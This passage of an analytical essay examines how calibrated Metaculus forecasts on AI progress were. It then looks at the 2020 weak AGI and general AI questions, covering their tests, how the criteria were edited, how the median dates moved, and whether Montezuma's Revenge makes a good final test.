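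Users also expected too many things to happen. Of 41 developments that could have occurred by a deadline, they expected about 17.5, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the probability of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. The true probability is higher because one advance can settle several AI questions, so they are not independent. Dillon also tried the more cautious forecasts at the lower quartile of users, which implied about 13.7 developments and a 25% probability of 11 or fewer.

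Another reason not to be too impressed by the Brier score is that a forecaster who knew in advance only that about 27% of the developments would occur, and who gave 27% every time, would have scored 0.196 on those 41 questions.

The date questions seem to contradict this, but a selection effect could make events appear to come early even if the forecasts were perfect. Of the 41 questions, seven had resolved, six of them before the median and five of those six before the lower quartile. A question from 2017 with a median of 2026 can only have resolved by 2021 if the event came early. Questions on events that come late are still open and aren't counted. The same effect applies to the programming, translation and first StarCraft questions in the table, while the Angry Birds and live poker questions are among those still open.

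To get around this problem, Dillon checked how many of all 41 date questions should have resolved by then. Eleven had at least a 25% chance of having done so. If we take the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, users expected nearly six of the eleven to have resolved. Four had, and a fifth perhaps should have, judging by the comments on it. This measure gives a slight sign that AI moved more slowly than users expected, and no sign that it moved faster.

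The forecasts failed most clearly on numeric questions. Half the results should have fallen between the lower and upper quartiles, but only two of 16 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, so few would do so only about once in 500 tries. Eight of the 14 misses were towards faster progress or less safety and six were the other way, so the main fault was overconfidence rather than a bias for or against AI. Both results inside the range were counts of research papers, which users can predict fairly well by extending a trend.

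Some misses had little to do with AI ability. Performance on some tasks did not improve because apparently nobody had tried. One system met the technical requirement, but its makers had not submitted the work to a journal, which the rules required. Another forecast missed because Bitcoin mining raised the price of graphics chips. The record was also incomplete because many AI questions were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote them had told Dillon of a plan to resolve up to 40 within weeks, but this had not happened 18 months later.

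Metaculus defended its AI record in 2023, after an analyst found a Brier score of 0.237 on a subset of its binary AI questions and described its performance as "near chance". Metaculus staff used all 64 resolved binary AI questions, averaged the forecasts over time, and found scores of 0.207 for the community prediction and 0.182 for the Metaculus prediction. In their simulation, the community would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if its probabilities were exactly right, because accurate forecasts still score poorly on questions whose true chances are close to 50%.

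Forecasts were better on the 88 numeric and date questions. Metaculus scored them with the continuous ranked probability score, which works like an average of Brier scores over every question of the form "Will the answer be below this value?" The community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, against 0.172 for a flat distribution. These scores are consistent with Dillon's finding about overconfidence, because a forecast can be much closer to the truth than a flat distribution and still have a range that is too narrow.

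Metaculus has made a good case that its users do better than chance. But chance here means a flat distribution or a constant 50%, which is easy to beat, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* notes that scores on the AI questions were worse than the average for all questions on the site.

Neither study gives a separate score for the questions from before 2020. Dillon's sample runs to 2021 and Metaculus' to 2023, and both mix AI abilities with other subjects; Metaculus' included company strategy, AI laws and hardware. The binary questions that Dillon could score all had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they show very little about how well users could forecast five or ten years ahead. The closest result to a separate score is for the 34 resolved questions on the AI subdomain, in which *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds no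 evidence of bias towards faster or slower progress. However, the forecasters on those questions were a select group, not the wider crowd that had forecast on Go and Angry Birds.

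## What carried over into the 2020 questions on the date of general AI?

Anthony (2020) asked when human-level AI would arrive in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. Anthony had already written the parity question and the question on the 2019/2020 Winograd contest. The weak AGI question opened on 18 January 2020, and Matthew Barnett's harder general AI question followed on 23 August. Each question has four tests that a single AI system must pass, and most of the eight tests resemble something Metaculus had asked about before.

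### The eight tests

The weak AGI question starts from the same problem as the 2017 announcement, which is that experts disagree widely. Its text, as copied in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites a survey in which half the AI researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth put that point at 2100 or later. Anthony hoped that Metaculus users could narrow the range. To count as weakly general, a system must be able to:

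- hold up reliably in a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which was for text conversation and which no program ever won;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset, or on a comparable set where humans score that well;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
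- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony described all of this as easy for a typical college-educated human. This overestimates the typical graduate, since about three in four SAT takers score below the mathematics threshold.

For the general AI question, Barnett asked only that "at least some humans" could do each task. The full text appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The system must be able to:

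- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robot hardware;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine;
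- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with a single attempt at each.

In both questions, the system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. The rule excludes a bundle of specialised programs joined together to pass the tests, but it leaves a lot to judgment. The text doesn't settle whether a language model that plans the car's assembly and a separate network that controls the finger movements would count as one system or two.

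Metaculus has edited both questions. The old web address of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* refers to the first "artificial general intelligence" system, without "weakly". The criteria for the general AI question mention a "circa-2021" car kit and link to the MMLU paper of September 2020, so at least part of them must have been written after the question opened in August. Metaculus also made this question easier by removing a minimum score. Manifold's copy requires 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, but the 75% minimum was gone by March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored the page. Forecasts from different years therefore don't all refer to exactly the same event.

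### Which tests have a documented ancestor?

| 2020 test | Possible forerunner | Evidence for a link |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner-type Turing test (weak) | Loebner Prize question in the AI Milestones series | Same prize, by name |
| Winograd schemas (weak) | 2018 question on the Winograd contest | Same author and same challenge |
| SAT mathematics (weak) | None known | None |
| Montezuma's Revenge (weak) | None confirmed | Mention of a "closely-related question" |
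| Adversarial Turing test (general) | Parity exam | Near-identical wording |
| Model car (general) | Milestone questions on robot dexterity and assembly | Resemblance |
| MMLU (general) | Parity exam | Resemblance |
| APPS (general) | "When will programs write programs for us?" | Resemblance |

The strongest evidence of direct borrowing is the wording of the parity exam. According to Manifold, its interviewers choose questions "designed to advantage" the three students, and Barnett's judges are to ask questions "designed to advantage human participants". Both sessions last two hours. But the shared phrase serves a different purpose in the parity exam, which, unlike Barnett's test, is not a Turing test.

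Barnett also borrowed from Anthony's weak AGI question. The paragraph on unified systems is almost the same in both, with "model assembly" in place of "videogame play".

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) opened on 31 January 2021, a year after the weak AGI question, so it can't have been a forerunner. Either Anthony's "closely-related question" was an older one, or Metaculus added the reference later. The 2021 question also limits play to 30 minutes, a 200th of what Anthony allowed.

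Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* may well predate the weak AGI question too, but its opening date is unconfirmed. In it, 791 people gave a 60% chance, and the question was closed and awaiting resolution at the end of 2024. Metaculus opened the question on the Loebner silver medal itself in September 2021, after the weak AGI question.

Anthony kept the subjects of the old contests but did not require the contests to be held. A Turing test only has to be "of the type" that would win the medal, and any comparable dataset can replace the Winograd competition, so the end of both events could not void the question. A credible statement from the developers that their system could pass is enough, whereas the parity question seems to require a formal exam. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority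 vote. Barnett let such a panel resolve the general AI question even without a demonstration or a statement.

Both questions also set the answer as the date when someone first publicly describes the system and its abilities. This avoids the kind of doubt that arose over the date of AlphaStar's win. It also means the answer can be a date in the past, since a panel could decide in 2028 that a system first described in 2026 had been good enough.

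### Four tests at once

In the milestone series, each advance had its own question, which could resolve independently. The 2020 questions require all four of their advances, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last.

Suppose each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passable by a certain year. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passable is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If any system good enough for one test is good enough for all, the chance is 80%. To reach a joint chance of 50% with independent tests, each would need a probability of about 84%. If three independent tests are at 99%, the joint chance depends almost entirely on the fourth, and is 48.5% when the fourth is at 50%.

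Scores on three of the tests in the weak AGI question probably tend to rise together, because the same language models improved at conversation, Winograd schemas and mathematics. Montezuma's Revenge is less closely tied to them. In the general AI question, the model car test differs from the others because it requires robotic hands as well as software. The rule that a single unified system must pass all four tests lowers the probability further in both questions.

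A forecast on the Turing test alone gives some idea of how much time the other requirements add. In a comment on *Barnettian AGI*, Barnett later called an earlier definition of AGI out of date and offered a newer question that defined a Turing test more carefully. That was probably Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which had a median of May 2029 in October 2025. The general AI question had a median of June 2033 at the time, four years later. The robotics requirement may account for much of the difference, but the medians also come from different groups of forecasters, with 175 on the Turing test question and about 1,800 on the general AI question.

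### What the dates add

On the parity question, users could only estimate the probability of parity before 2040. In 2020 Metaculus used the date format for questions on general AI, so forecasts could visibly shift by decades.

The table's medians for 2020, the earlier part of 2022, and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Those for October 2022 come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the rest come from saved copies of Metaculus pages.

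| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open |
| Earlier in 2022 | October 2042 | Not given |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | 2026 | Not given |
| Around the start of 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 4 April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
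| After 10 November 2026 | Not given | 15 April 2030 |

The first figure deserves little weight because only about 20 people had forecast by then, compared with 747 by 2023. But the forecast date fell from 2042 to 2028 within 2022, which is far more than a few new forecasters should have moved it.

The weak AGI median moved later after 2023, and much of that shift can be explained by time passing without a qualifying system, rather than by users losing confidence in AI. At the start of 2025, users put 25% of their probability before 10 September 2025. When that day passed without a qualifying system, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have removed that 25% and taken the median of what remained. This new median would be the old forecast's 62.5% point, somewhere between its median of December 2026 and its upper quartile of October 2029. The actual median in October 2025 was 17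 October 2027, which is within that range, so the ten-month delay was consistent with no change of opinion.

Between the June and July 2026 Metaculus pages, however, the weak AGI median moved about ten months earlier and the general AI median more than two years earlier. The passage of time alone can't explain a shift to earlier dates. In July, the quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029 for weak AGI, and March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI. The upper quartile for general AI had been June 2041 in June, so it moved even more than the median. The most recent figure, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, is another seven months earlier. That question was still open in November 2026, and the weak AGI question was open in July.

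The July medians are 38 months apart, but users may have expected a different delay between the two events. The median answer to another question on the same page, about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a general AI that can assemble a model car. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. Still, some forecasters probably expected an AI that surpasses people intellectually before one that could meet all of Barnett's conditions.

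### Why a median can't be set beside the parity forecast

The general AI forecast is a range of dates, while the parity forecast is a probability before 2040, so comparing them requires working out the chance of general AI by 2040 from the date forecast. In late October 2025, the general AI question had a median of June 2033 and an upper quartile of June 2045, so its users gave general AI between a 50% and a 75% chance by 2040. The parity forecast was 96% in November, at least 21 percentage points higher.

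The events are different enough to explain a gap of that size. A machine can pass the parity exam without having hands or seeming human. The general AI question is also open for far longer, with a range that extends to the end of 2199. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had 1.7% of the probability after that date. The parity forecast also partly reflects guesses about how Metaculus will resolve the parity question.

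The comparison had changed by July 2026, when the general AI question's upper quartile was October 2036, putting the probability of general AI by 2040 above 75%. The two forecasts may have become close, but the quartiles alone can't show how close.

### Is Montezuma's Revenge a good last hurdle?

People have disagreed about which of Anthony's tests would be passed last. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that it would be the Turing test, because it is the only one of the four with an opponent who is trying to make the machine fail. By 2025 attention had shifted to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weak AGI question as "resolved in spirit" and held open by that game. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argued in a post on 14 February 2026 that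 leading models had met all the milestones except the Atari test.

Mollick may be right about ability, but the Turing test is harder to pass than the two written tests. The system has to pass it "reliably", and a judge can identify a machine, even if it talks well, by exploiting habits that have little to do with intelligence, for example by making a request that commercial chatbots refuse. Under the unified rule, different models that each passed one test would not count.

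Montezuma's Revenge was a good choice of game in 2020 because it gives a program that learns by trial and error from its score almost no feedback. In the game, released in 1984, an explorer moves through underground rooms full of traps, and the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Experts had underestimated this difficulty before. For example, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 70% chance that AI would play the game at a superhuman level in 2017, and it did not.

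Three months after Anthony's question opened, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that this was probably enough to settle a prediction from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. But Agent57 was far from passing Anthony's test. It was a specialised game player, and it learned from billions of frames, while the test's 100 hours of play come to 21.6 million frames at 60 frames per second. The test is demanding because it requires a general system that can learn the game with little practice.

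That combination is still worth testing, but an old and famous game is now a poor way to test it. Maps and walkthroughs are widely available online, and a language model may have trained on dozens of them before it plays. Anthony limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but did not limit text about the game, so a system could pass largely by recalling where the keys are.

Unfamiliar games avoid this problem. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on a general model in game-like environments whose rules it had to work out. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions. This is strong evidence that a general model can learn a new game quickly, the ability Anthony's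 test was meant to capture. It is weaker evidence about Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must also time jumps over moving enemies. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer through its screen, still struggled with spatial relationships in video games.

If the 1984 game is the only test left, the date of weak AGI now depends partly on whether a laboratory has its best general model play it. A developer could also resolve the question by credibly stating that its system would pass, but no laboratory had done so to Metaculus' satisfaction by July 2026.
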